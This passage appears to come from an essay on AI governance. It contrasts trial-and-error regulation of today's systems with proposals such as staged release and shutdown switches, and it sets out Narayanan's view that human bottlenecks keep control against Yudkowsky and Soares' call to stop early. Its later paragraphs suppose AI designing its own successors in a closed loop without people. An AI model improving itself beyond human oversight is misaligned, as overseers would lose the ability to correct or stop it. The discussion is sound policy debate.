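In most present uses of AI, a single failure does limited harm. A chatbot gives a wrong answer, a programmer finds a bug in generated code, or a driverless taxi hits another car. The company can usually correct or withdraw the system, unless the model's weights are public. Trial and error suits these uses fairly well, although shared faults and slow harms need separate attention. Makrehchi (*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, 2025) similarly thinks that standards, audits and liability can govern most uses today. For extreme uses, he recommends staged release, shutdown switches and limits that take effect when a model reaches a given level of ability.

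The two sides differ mainly over AI that does not exist yet, especially AI that designs its own successors without people. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task that someone can specify, because the work between tasks is hard to define. He thinks this bottleneck helps keep people in control. But he accepts that this could change if AI improved itself in a fully closed loop, and he considers that loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing a developer uses.

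When Narayanan wrote, 0% of work was still at the highest level of Anthropic's automation scale. Even that level seems to mean AI doing whole tasks alone, not building its successor, so he would expect people to have time to see a closed loop coming and regulate it. Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to stop well before that point because they do not think anyone can tell in advance which step will be the last one people can undo.
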